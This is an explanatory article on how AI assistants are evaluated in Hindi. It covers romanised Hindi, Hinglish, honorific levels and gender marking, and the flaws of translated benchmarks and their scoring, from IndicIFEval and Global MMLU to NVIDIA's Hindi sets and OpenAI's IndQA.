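# Evaluating AI assistants in Hindi: what English-centred benchmarks miss

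## How people write Hindi to an assistant, and how assistants are tested

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule. Most well-known benchmarks began in English, and many of the versions in other languages are translations. Hindi differs from English in script, grammar and how people type it, so a model can do well on these benchmarks and still answer a Hindi speaker in the wrong script, too rudely, or in words the person would never use.

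India's 2011 census, the last one completed, counted about 528 million people with Hindi as their mother tongue, some 44% of the population. That figure includes speakers of Bhojpuri, Rajasthani and many other related varieties, so fewer people grew up with standard Hindi. It also leaves out people who speak Hindi as a second language.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. In November its managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, told The Economic Times that India now had more weekly users than any other country, and that their number had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) pointed out that Singh gave neither a January baseline nor a current total, so 200 million would be a guess. None of these figures separates people who write in Hindi from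 people who write in English or Tamil. About a billion Indians do not use English as their primary language, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), which announced a benchmark of questions on Indian culture. That figure is a rough upper bound on how many people need an assistant in Hindi.

### One request, four forms

Someone asking an assistant how to borrow money can write the question in at least four forms.

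| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| English | What do I have to do to get this loan? |
| Hindi in Devanagari | इस कर्ज़ के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? |
| Romanised Hindi | Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| Hinglish | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |

Word for word, the romanised line runs "this loan for, to-me what to-do will-fall". The last verb, *padega*, expresses obligation.

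Standard Hindi is written in Devanagari, which runs from left to right and has no capital letters. Some ordinary English test items, such as instructions to answer in capitals, therefore do not work in Devanagari.

Romanised Hindi is Hindi typed in Latin letters, and it has no fixed spelling. The consonant in the middle of पड़ेगा sounds somewhere between an English *d* and *r*, so some people type *padega* and others *parega*. Some also double the final vowel and type *padegaa*. Other romanised words look like English ones. *Is* can mean "this", and the Hindi for "I" is usually typed *main*, so readers need the neighbouring words to tell which language is meant.

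Code-mixing means using Hindi and English words and grammar within one sentence or conversation, and the result is commonly called Hinglish. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, give the Hinglish line in the table as an example of how bilingual people type, and they attribute the habit to character limits, typing by sound on phones, and convenience. The line uses an English noun in a Hindi sentence, with *ke liye* ("for") after the noun and the verb at the end. By textbook standards it also has a small slip, because *yeh* ("this") should change to *is* before a noun followed by *ke liye*. A translator preparing a test item would probably correct this, making the item a little less like what people send.

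Mixing can go much further. *Is loan ke liye apply karne ka process kya hai?* ("What is the process for applying for this loan?") has three English words, one of which, *apply*, combines with the Hindi *karna* ("to do") to form a new verb. OpenAI listed Hinglish as a separate language in IndQA, alongside Hindi and English, because switching between the two is so common in conversation.

### Respect, gender and vocabulary in the reply

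To answer, the assistant has to choose among three Hindi words for "you", a choice English does not require, and the verb changes with the word. Here is one line of a reply at each honorific level, the degree of respect that Hindi marks in pronouns and verbs.

| Level | Reply | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| *tu*, intimate | तू पहले यह फ़ॉर्म भर। (*Tu pehle yeh form bhar.*) | you-intimate first this form fill-intimate |
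| *tum*, familiar | तुम पहले यह फ़ॉर्म भरो। (*Tum pehle yeh form bharo.*) | you-familiar first this form fill-familiar |
| *aap*, formal | आप पहले यह फ़ॉर्म भरिए। (*Aap pehle yeh form bhariye.*) | you-formal first this form fill-formal |

All three translate into English as "First fill in this form." People use *tu* with close friends, small children and God, and to insult a stranger. They use *tum* with friends and younger people. A bank clerk speaking to a customer would say *aap*. Speakers often drop the pronoun, but the verb ending still shows the level of formality. In casual speech, people also say *aap bharo*, which combines the formal pronoun with the familiar verb and is not allowed in standard grammar. A program that counted only pronouns would classify that reply as fully formal.

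Kumar (2021), in *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts*, lists other signals of respect in Hindi: the particle *ji* after a name, the softener *zara* ("just"), conditional sentences, and verb forms for suggesting and wishing. For example, *Zara yeh form bhar dijiye* is close to "could you just fill in this form". Kumar also separates appropriate language from polite language. An honorific pronoun used to an elder is merely appropriate, so nobody notices it, but leaving it out may give offence. A test that rewards conspicuous courtesy could therefore overlook a missing honorific, the failure a Hindi speaker would feel most.

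Hindi also marks respect for the person being discussed. "The manager will come tomorrow" is *manager kal aayega* without respect and *manager kal aayenge* with it. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), a study of Hindi and Bengali honorifics, explains that *ji* is optional, while formal writing often requires the respectful verb form.

Hindi verbs can also show gender, including the speaker's own. A man who wants a loan says *main loan lena chahta hoon*, and a woman says *main loan lena chahti hoon*. The request in the table doesn't show the customer's gender, because *padega* agrees with the thing to be done, not the person who must do it. But the assistant needs *sakta* or *sakti* to say "I can help", which gives it a grammatical gender. It also needs *chahte* or *chahti* to ask "Do you want to apply online?", so it has to guess the customer's gender unless it can word the question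 to avoid marking it.

Register, the style of language that fits a situation, varies separately from respect, so a reply can get one right and the other wrong. Standard Hindi draws much of its formal and technical vocabulary from Sanskrit, while everyday speech uses many words from Persian, Arabic and English. A loan can be *rin* on a bank notice, *karz* at home and *loan* in a text message. *Pehle aavedan patra bhariye* ("First fill in the application") is as respectful as the *aap* line in the table, but a person who typed *loan* may have to pause at *aavedan patra*.

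Nearly all of these distinctions disappear in English. The four requests become the same question, the three replies become the same instruction, and *sakta* and *sakti* both become "can". An English test can score the ways English sounds polite or stiff, but it can't detect a slip from *aap* to *tum*, because both are "you" in English.

### From prompts to a score

Das and colleagues took 700 items in English, 100 from each of seven tasks, including school mathematics, sentiment and the detection of toxic text. They produced each item in four Indian languages at three levels of mixing with English, making 8,400 versions in all.

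Next, the researchers send every prompt to each model under the same conditions and keep the answers. Das and colleagues ran their models both with no worked examples in the prompt and with three, and the same model can score differently in the two set-ups.

A scoring rule then turns each answer into a number. For tasks with a fixed set of labels the rule can be very plain: the answer must match the stored label exactly. That works for "is this review positive, neutral or negative?" It does not work for the loan, where many different answers would be good ones. Open questions usually need a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which someone or something scores the answer. For each of the 2,278 questions in IndQA, experts wrote criteria and attached points to them, and a language model checks which ones the answer meets. The score is

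points for the criteria met ÷ total points available.

A rubric for the loan question might give 4 points for naming the documents, 3 for explaining how the bank checks income, and 3 for warning against agents who want a fee in advance. An answer that names the documents and gives the warning would score 7 out of 10. It would get the same score if it were in English or stiff official Hindi, or addressed the customer as *tu*, unless the rubric included a criterion for language or register.

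An automatic grader, or "LLM judge", is a language model that scores answers in place of a person. A similarity formula can also score answers by comparing them with a reference answer. One common formula, chrF, counts the short runs of characters that two texts share. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but पड़ेगा and *padega* are the same word and share no characters, so a correct romanised answer would score close to zero against a reference answer in Devanagari. Das and colleagues used chrF to check that their mixed sentences had kept the meaning of the English originals. Bengali and Tamil scored higher than Hindi, which they explain by saying that those versions preserved more of the English. The scores therefore reflected leftover English words, at least partly, as well as meaning.

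An average score can hide poor results for a small group of users. For example, a test might have 1,000 prompts, 50 of them in romanised Hindi. A model that answers 40% of those 50 correctly and 90% of the rest would score 87.5% overall. Raising its accuracy on the romanised prompts to 90% would add only 2.5 points to that score, but people who type that way would go from getting mostly wrong answers to mostly right ones.

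### Where the Hindi speaker drops out

A test can miss what Hindi speakers need because of the questions it chooses. A question about American credit scores may be translated into perfect Hindi and still be irrelevant to a farmer asking about a Kisan Credit Card, an Indian scheme for farm loans. When OpenAI launched IndQA, it complained that current multilingual tests consist mostly of translation and multiple-choice tasks and do not capture context, culture and history. OpenAI was introducing an alternative to those tests, but the loan example suggests the complaint is fair.

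A benchmark in clean Devanagari doesn't measure how well an assistant handles the same question typed with romanised spellings such as *parega* and *padegaa*, or spoken over traffic noise. If software first converts the speech to text, the model receives any transcription mistake as if the user had typed it.

An assistant may also answer in the wrong language. A person who writes *mujhe kya karna padega* can read Hindi in Latin letters, but may be slower in Devanagari or in English. Accuracy scores don't capture this problem, because the final number in a mathematics answer can be correct whatever language surrounds it. Das and colleagues therefore count separately how often a model reverts to English after a mixed prompt. Their prompts told the models to keep to the user's style. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so the problem could well be more common in daily use.

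Tone is hard to define, so scoring can fail even when a test's designers care about it. Kumar asked two annotators to sort the same 150 Hindi blog comments into neutral, appropriate, polite and impolite. They agreed on only half at first, and on about 80% after revising their labels with a more detailed manual. Kumar attributed most of the early disagreement to unclear categories, which better instructions can fix. But the two trained annotators still disagreed on about a fifth of the comments, and an automatic grader with a single line about "politeness" in its rubric gets much less guidance than they had.

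Finally, a benchmark that sends text straight to the model doesn't test the rest of the product, such as the microphone, the voice that reads answers aloud and the menus. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) found Indian use above the global median for every tool it measured except Voice Mode, the feature for spoken conversation. The data have no breakdown by language, so they can't show whether poor Hindi speech is the cause. People may avoid talking to a phone for many other reasons, including shared rooms and patchy connections. Still, OpenAI seems to think there is something to fix, as it was building Hindi voices in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). For someone who would rather ask about the loan aloud, the quality of those voices may matter more than a few points on any written test.

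## English tests translated or adapted into Hindi

Translating an existing English test is the cheapest way to test a model in Hindi, and it allows the most direct comparison between the two languages. If a model solves a problem in English but fails a sound Hindi translation of it, the language caused the failure. Two unrelated sets of questions can't show this, because one set may be harder.

*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) translates and adapts IFEval, a 2023 set of 541 English prompts, for 14 Indian languages. The prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing three paragraphs or using a certain word twice. Native speakers rejected bad prompts, and the researchers compared models' scores on the 321 prompts that remained in every language. A model earned credit for a prompt only if it followed every instruction in it.

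| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 79.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 28.0 |

GPT-5 succeeded on about seven fewer of the 321 prompts in Hindi than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, succeeded on about 90 fewer. A company choosing a cheap model for a Hindi service would want to know about this drop, which the English scores don't show.

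### The rule about capital letters

Some of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction concern capitals, such as those requiring the whole reply to be in capital letters or all in lower case. In Hindi, a question about a loan with the capital-letters instruction attached would read: इस कर्ज़ के बारे में बताइए और पूरा जवाब बड़े अक्षरों में लिखिए। ("Tell me about this loan, and write the whole answer in capital letters.") The Hindi for "capital letters", *bade akshar*, literally means "big letters". Devanagari has no capitals, so a person could comply only by making the writing larger.

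A scoring program also mishandles instructions to write in all capitals or all lower case. Python's standard checks for capitals and lower case both return "false" when a text contains no letters that have a case, so a reply entirely in Devanagari always fails both instructions. If the reply includes EMI, the usual Indian abbreviation for a monthly loan instalment, the check for capitals returns "true", because the only letters with a case are capitals.

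Test makers have handled this in different ways. *M-IFEval* (2025), which adapted the test for three other languages, removed the rules about case from its Japanese version, since Japanese writing has no case either. NVIDIA's Hindi version also leaves them out. Jayakumar and colleagues kept them and added "Respond in English." to the prompt before translating it. They reasoned that an English prompt implies that the answer should be in English, and that translating the prompt into Hindi removes this implication.

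That is logical, but it changes the skill being tested, because the model must now read Hindi and answer in English capitals. These items produced Hindi's largest gap with English, averaging 28 percentage points, compared with 11 to 16 for the other kinds of instruction. Some models answered in Hindi, and others answered in English but not in capitals. The missing capitals probably matter to almost nobody, but answering in the wrong language matters to anyone who drafts an English letter with instructions in Hindi.

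Translation also can't produce instructions that an English test didn't need. *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, raises this objection to Multi-IF, an earlier set that carried IFEval's instruction types into Hindi and six other languages. A Hindi speaker might well tell an assistant to use *aap*, the polite "you", throughout, or to write Hindi in Latin letters. No translated item tests the use of *aap*, because English has only one "you". Jayakumar and colleagues would like future tests to include instructions on romanisation and on Indian number units such as the lakh (100,000).

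### How a fluent translation can change the question

Even when a rule exists in Hindi, translating a test item may change the task. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) catalogues the ways this happens. (AI4Bharat is a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras whose members also built IndicIFEval.) The researchers gave leading language models a generic instruction to translate two English tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). The translations were mostly fluent, and the researchers looked for items where the task had changed anyway.

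Some translation errors change the correct answer, as when the translator drops "except" from a question that begins "Scientists consider all of the following except". Others make two options identical. Hindi *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and the verb shows which is meant, so a question with those two words alone as options would list *kal* twice. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat warn of less obvious cases, such as a list that includes "observation", "prediction", "theory" and "hypothesis", where a translator may use one everyday word for several scientific terms.

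A translation error that looks minor can ruin a question. In one genetics question, the options include RR, Rr and rr, where a capital letter stands for a dominant gene and a small letter for a recessive one. Spelled out in Devanagari, all three become आरआर, so even a student who understood the biology could only guess.

In programming tasks, a loose Hindi equivalent for a technical term changes which program is correct. A "list" and a "tuple", for example, are different objects in Python. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, report that ordinary machine translation also tends to damage code, mathematical notation and JSON, a format for structured data. They used a language model to translate only the prose around such material. But capable models introduce an error that simpler software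 doesn't. If an English task mentions a dictionary when the program needs a list, the model may correct the mistake while translating, without flagging the change. The Hindi item is then better than the English one, so the two are no longer comparable.

Translation can also create a mismatch between a question and its answer key. For example, a prompt may require the word "loan", which the scoring program stores in a separate field. If translation software produces *karz* in the prompt and *rin* in the stored field, a model that follows the prompt will fail. Jayakumar and colleagues avoided this by translating the keyword first, inserting it into the English prompt, and then translating the rest.

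Differences in grammar are harder to adapt for. "Month" is *mahina* on its own but *mahine* in *is mahine mein* ("in this month"), so a program searching for the exact word *mahina* would miss it in that phrase. An English reply can begin with "For", but a Hindi reply can't begin with the equivalent, *ke liye*, because it has to follow its noun. Models in the IndicIFEval study were good at avoiding forbidden words and much worse at including required ones, and inflection may be part of the reason.

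Foreign settings are easier to repair. Jayakumar and colleagues changed "President of USA" to "Prime Minister of India" where they could. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what it calls localisation, in which a child's Thanksgiving becomes Diwali, with lamps and sweets. In the paper's comparison, which covered five languages but not Hindi, models scored 7–22% lower on machine-translated prompts than on localised ones. The size of the effect in Hindi is therefore unknown, but a bad translation usually makes a model look worse at a language than it is.

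### Faults that nobody notices

A Hindi reader can see a wrong translation but not a fault in the scoring program. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat read IndicIFEval's prompts alongside its scoring code, they repaired 3,188 faults across the 14 languages. In 2,171 cases, the program never enforced the rule. In another 531, it wrongly identified where words begin and end, a common problem in software designed around English, which may treat a Devanagari vowel sign as a break between words. In 379, it replaced an Indian letter with a random Latin one, so a model told to use श six times might have been scored on how many times it used *q*.

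The scores in the table above are approximate because they predate these repairs by eight months. An unenforced rule inflates a model's score, while a broken word count lowers it. Most of the script problems don't affect English, so scoring errors could account for some of the gap between the two columns.

The faults may also explain a result in the other half of IndicIFEval. For that half, Jayakumar and colleagues used a language model to write new prompts around passages of Indian text, and native speakers checked them. In Hindi, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91.0% on the translated prompts to 58.9% on the new ones, while Llama 3.2 1B rose from 27.1% to 60.8%. The two halves use different prompts, and the new ones have no English version, so a drop between the halves doesn't measure anything by itself. But a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to follow Hindi instructions better than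 Gemini 3 Pro. The later audit found more faulty items in this half than in the translated one, so the scoring is the first thing to suspect.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tried using software on a large scale to catch bad translations before a test was released. One model translated each item, and another scored the translation out of 100 and marked the errors. Anything below 98 went back for correction. Almost 90% passed the first time, but when native speakers reviewed a random fifth of the items that had passed, they judged 26.9% of the reviewed items invalid.

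That figure covers all the languages together, but reviewers accepted nearly 96% of the Nepali items they saw and under half of the Tamil ones. The most common fault was English terminology that the translator had left unchanged or only respelled. Counting this as a fault may be too strict for Hindi, since a programmer in Delhi says *list* and might have to think to find a pure Hindi term. Reviewers corrected only the items they saw, so if the sample was typical, about a quarter of the accepted items that nobody reviewed have similar faults.

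### What MMLU asks a Hindi speaker to know

MMLU, a 2020 test, has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its questions came from English sources, and some subjects, such as US history, are American. OpenAI later had professionals translate the test into 14 languages, including Hindi, and published the result as MMMLU.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) produced a version of MMLU in 42 languages and examined the questions' content as well as their wording. For Hindi, they translated the questions with Google Translate, then hired professionals to correct the output. The professionals, who worked on four languages including Hindi, edited an average of 789 questions per language, more than a third of those they reviewed.

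Singh and colleagues drew 50 English questions from each subject, 2,850 in total. At least three people judged whether answering each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. By majority vote, 28% of the questions did. Among those that needed regional knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels and South Asian culture for 4%. One whole subject, Moral Scenarios, requires judging behaviour by US moral standards. Because every subject supplied 50 questions regardless of its size, the share in the full test could be somewhat higher or lower than 28%.

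Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, then separately on its culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. Rankings in Hindi and Chinese were affected most, although models moved only one or two places in Hindi.

Some of that difference arises because the neutral questions make up 72% of the sample used for the original ranking, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble it. The sensitive part has only 792 questions, more than half of them from the humanities, so a model could climb because it is good at philosophy. Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version by Singh and colleagues, has 200 questions of each kind, and rankings still moved more on the sensitive half. The effect is therefore probably real, but the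 gap between 3.4 and 5.7 likely overstates it.

Regardless of rankings, the more serious problem for a Hindi speaker is that a model will do well on the sensitive questions if it knows American government and can read Hindi. It may still know nothing about how a village council works.

### NVIDIA's five Hindi sets

One approach is to translate the material that still works in Hindi and rewrite the rest. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, does this for five well-known English tests.

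| Set | What a model has to do | Items | Source of the Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval-Hi | Follow instructions that a program can check | 848 | New prompts on Indian themes |
| MT-Bench-Hi | Answer a question and a follow-up | 200 | New prompts in four categories; checked translations in four |
| GSM8K-Hi | Solve school arithmetic problems | 1,319 | Machine translation; people read every item |
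| ChatRAG-Hi | Answer questions from supplied documents | 5,948 | Machine translation with filters; people read a sample |
| BFCL-Hi | Pick the right software function for a request | 2,251 | Machine translation alone |

At most 1,048 of the 10,566 items, about a tenth, were originally written in Hindi. Five NVIDIA employees, who spoke Hindi as a first or second language, spent ten weeks on the IFEval-Hi prompts. They kept 22 of the original instruction types and applied them to Indian subjects. In one prompt, the model has to write a letter of at least 200 words to a friend about the government's "Make in India" campaign, using no commas and including the word *Bharat* ("India") at least three times. For MT-Bench-Hi, the team wrote new questions on writing, role play, the humanities and extracting information, and translated those on science, mathematics, reasoning and coding.

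Translation was tempting for the arithmetic set because good word problems take skill to write and the English ones already existed. But phrases such as "10 less than half the age of" are easy to garble in translation, and the annotators flagged about 10% of the machine translations. The translated problems mostly kept their original settings. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at a farmers' market for two dollars each. The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars in any language, so the item is a fair test of arithmetic, even if the setting is unfamiliar to most people in Lucknow.

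The last two sets received much less human attention. For ChatRAG-Hi, the team translated each answer into Hindi and back into English, and kept the Hindi if the two English versions closely matched. When they didn't, often because the answer was only a word or two long, a language model translated it again with more context. People then checked a sample, which the paper gives as 5% in one place and about 10% in another. One question is about the etiquette of taking a baby into first class on a Japanese bullet train.

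Nobody checked BFCL-Hi. One of its requests, to rotate an image and flip it, uses *kshaitij roop se* for "horizontally", which is correct but has the formality of a geometry textbook. Most people would type *horizontal*. The model must match this formal Hindi request to a function that keeps its English name.

Kamath and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, three of them at more than one reasoning setting. The table shows five of the 15. GPT-4o, a language model, scored the MT-Bench-Hi answers out of 10, and the other columns are out of 100.

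| Model | MT-Bench-Hi | BFCL-Hi | GSM8K-Hi | IFEval-Hi | ChatRAG-Hi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 8.70 | 64.90 | 96.27 | 76.80 | 31.82 |
| Sarvam-M, reasoning on | 8.60 | 59.53 | 84.40 | 74.06 | 37.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.31 | 62.42 | 78.12 | 67.72 | 45.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.17 | 49.53 | 86.27 | 68.66 | 47.46 |
| Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi 4B | 6.01 | 52.82 | 47.31 | 51.65 | 36.07 |

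OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B leads on four of the five sets here but comes last on ChatRAG-Hi, behind a model a thirtieth of its size. ChatRAG-Hi uses F1, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and a stored reference. A correct answer loses points if it is longer or worded differently, which may explain GPT-OSS-120B's low score. Extra training on Indian languages seems to help. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from an Indian company, beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama on three sets, and NVIDIA's own 4-billion-parameter Hindi model beats that Llama at choosing functions.

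The MT-Bench-Hi column is the least trustworthy because its grader, GPT-4o, may favour GPT-OSS, which comes from the same company, and may miss subtleties in Hindi. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Kamath and colleagues also copied IFEval's rules and difficulty levels so that the Hindi scores could be compared with English ones. The team's new prompts made the test more relevant, but they also made this comparison only partly valid. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 76.80 is for prompts about Indian festivals and history that have no English equivalents, so subtracting it from an English score would mix the effect of the language with the effect of the questions.

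### Scores near the ceiling

Those were open models from 2025. The leading commercial models are close to the maximum score on the best-known translated test. In early December 2026, the *Hindi Language* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 94 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 92. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 91. The best English score was 95, according to the company's *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*. None of the top five came out in late 2026, probably because the company hasn't run the newest models on this test.

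According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its Hindi index consists of a single test, Global-MMLU Lite, which each model takes once. The test has about 400 four-option questions per language, so random guessing would score about 25. The two-point gap between first and second place is therefore about eight questions, and a score of 94 has a margin of error of a little over two points either way.

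The format matters even more, because a short program scores only the letter at the end of the model's reply. The rest of the reply doesn't affect the score, so a model could reason in very poor Hindi and still score 94. The index measures how well a model understands written Hindi questions on academic subjects. Half of the questions were chosen because they need cultural or regional knowledge, which is mostly Western.

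In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, from its main index. The index is primarily in English and now includes tasks such as producing business documents from thousands of files and changing code in real software projects. Models are still tested in Hindi with the kind of exam that the company no longer uses to rank them in English.

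Open models also score close to the maximum on several translated tests. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report averages across Indian languages, without a separate figure for Hindi. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 97.8% on a translated version of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 99.7% on HumanEval, a coding test. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 97.2% and 97.9%. The two models are nearly equal on these tests, but when another model graded their replies to open requests, Gemma received 4.92 for the quality of its language and Nemotron 2.79. An automatic grader is no substitute for Hindi speakers, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss, and it does not show up in the mathematics scores.

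Harder questions would restore some of the spread in scores. On 12 translated problems from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, the best open model averaged 57.6%, and the other three with a score were all below 30%. Such problems would help separate models by mathematical ability, but they wouldn't show which model writes better Hindi.

### When a translated test is the right one

These tests are still worth keeping, because much of what people ask an assistant is the same everywhere. A student in Patna revising photosynthesis needs the same facts as one in Ohio. In the *Global MMLU* sample, 72% of the questions needed no particular cultural knowledge, including almost all of the science and medical questions. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the test, with better translations and separate scores for culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions.

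A low score on a well-translated test is also useful evidence. If Llama 3.1 8B can follow an instruction in English but not in Hindi, local knowledge will not make it a good Hindi assistant. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is a good assistant, because it may still fail at what the English test left out. Translated tests are therefore more useful for ruling out weak models than for choosing among good ones, and fewer of the leading models now fail them.

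Questions written in India can also be flawed. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat removed more than 3,500 entries from MILU, a large set of questions from Indian examinations, many of them because part of the question was missing. They recommend using translated, localised and native tests together, since comparing languages and reflecting local life are different goals. Translated tests help compare languages. Localised tests keep the structure of a task but change its setting. Native questions are needed when the ability being tested depends on local knowledge, as it does in much of IndQA.

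A translated question about a loan can test whether a model calculates compound interest correctly in Hindi. A localised version would use an Indian bank and give the amount in rupees, using lakh, which would catch a model that misreads 1,50,000, the Indian way of writing 150,000. Translation cannot produce a question about whether a tenant farmer without papers for the land can get a Kisan Credit Card, because no English test contained one.

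## Test questions written in India by native speakers

Writing a question about tenant farmers and the Kisan Credit Card requires knowing how farm loans work in India. For IndQA, a benchmark released in November 2025, OpenAI recruited 261 Indian experts with native-level command of the languages they wrote in. OpenAI says they include a chess grandmaster, an actor with more than 750 Telugu films and an architecture professor who studies the temples of Odisha. The experts wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, on ten subjects including food, religion, law, film and everyday life. An even split would give each language about 190 questions.

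With each question, the expert supplied an ideal answer, a list of weighted criteria, and an English translation so that outsiders could check the question. Other experts reviewed the result, and the first expert revised it until they approved.

### How the criteria become a score

An IndQA criterion can name something a good answer should include or something it should avoid. Take the question शादी में 500 की जगह 501 रुपये क्यों देते हैं? ("Why do people give 501 rupees at a wedding and not 500?"). An invented rubric for it might award points like this:

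| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the extra rupee stands for growth and continuing good fortune | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mentions that 501 can't be split equally in two | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds that people do this on other happy occasions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't claim that the law requires it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Reply A meets two criteria and scores 60%. Reply B meets three but scores 50%, because it misses the one the expert cared about most. Someone who asked a friend this question would probably be satisfied with Reply A, so a usable answer can score only 60%. An overall score of 35% on IndQA therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the answers were wrong.

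A language model can check single criteria more easily than it can judge whether a whole reply is good, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with the experts.

### Keeping the questions that models failed

OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5) and kept it only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer. It did this to leave room for improvement, since the best models already score close to the maximum on translated tests such as MMMLU.

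This kind of filter lowers scores, and it lowers some companies' scores more than others'. Suppose two models from different companies each answer 90 of 100 draft questions acceptably. If one company keeps only the ten questions its own model failed, that model's score drops from 90% to zero. If only four of the other model's ten failures are among the questions kept, it scores 60%.

IndQA's filter is milder than this, because it used several models and a reply that isn't acceptable can still earn some points. o3 could therefore help select the questions and still score 28.1%. OpenAI published its launch results as charts, and Adda247's *IndQA*, a page on an Indian exam-preparation site, gives them as numbers. The page is a weak source, and its list of the benchmark's languages leaves out English, but its figure of 34.9% for GPT-5 matches press reports.

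| Model | IndQA score (%) | Did OpenAI use it to filter questions? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 34.9 | For part of the set |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5 | No |
| o3, high reasoning | 28.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 | No |

GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro is small enough to be chance. The filter probably lowered GPT-5's score, so its lead might have been larger on the unfiltered drafts. OpenAI warns that the filter could put all its models at a disadvantage, and it could easily have determined the order of Grok 4 and o3, which are 0.4 points apart. But the filter can't explain all the results, because GPT-4 Turbo wasn't used to choose the questions and still came last.

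The filter causes a smaller problem for OpenAI's plan to use IndQA to track its own models over time. A model's answers vary between attempts, so o3 would have passed some of the questions it failed if it had tried them again. The first OpenAI model not used in the filtering will answer some of these questions correctly even if it knows no more about India than o3 did. OpenAI said it would share results for later models, but scores for 2026 models do not seem to be public, and the launch table covers only assistants available in late 2025.

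The scores by language are even harder to interpret. Adda247 reports that GPT-5 did best in Hindi (about 45%) and Hinglish (about 44%), and worst in Bengali and Telugu. Each language has its own questions, so the low scores don't support the site's conclusion that there are gaps in how models handle those scripts. OpenAI itself says the test is not a ranking of languages. The filter also makes the difficulty vary by language. If OpenAI's models were already good at Hindi, only very hard Hindi drafts survived, while more ordinary drafts could survive in a language they were weaker in. This would tend to make the models' ability look more even across languages than it is.

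The one-point gap between the Hindi score (45%) and the Hinglish score (44%) is also not a reliable measure of how much worse an assistant does when a user mixes Hindi with English. The two sets contain different questions, and with perhaps 190 in each, either score could be off by about five points.

### Why GPT-5 scores 91 on one Hindi test and 45 on another

GPT-5 scored 91 on Artificial Analysis' Hindi index, which uses a translated test with four options per question. Its overall score on IndQA is 56 points lower, but this gap does not necessarily measure how much Indian knowledge GPT-5 lacks.

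About ten points of the gap are there because 34.9% is an average over 12 languages, and the Hindi score is about 45%. Guessing accounts for another three, because a model that knows 88% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will get a quarter of the remaining 12% right and score 91%.

Several overlapping causes account for the remaining gap of about 43 points. OpenAI's experts set out to write hard questions, and the filter then removed most of those that OpenAI's models could handle. The scoring is also stricter, because full credit on IndQA requires an answer to include everything the expert thought important, while the translated test requires only one correct letter. Ignorance of India surely contributes too, but these scores can't show how much. GPT-5's score on the drafts that OpenAI discarded, or on an English test about American life built and filtered in the same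 way, would help to estimate its share.

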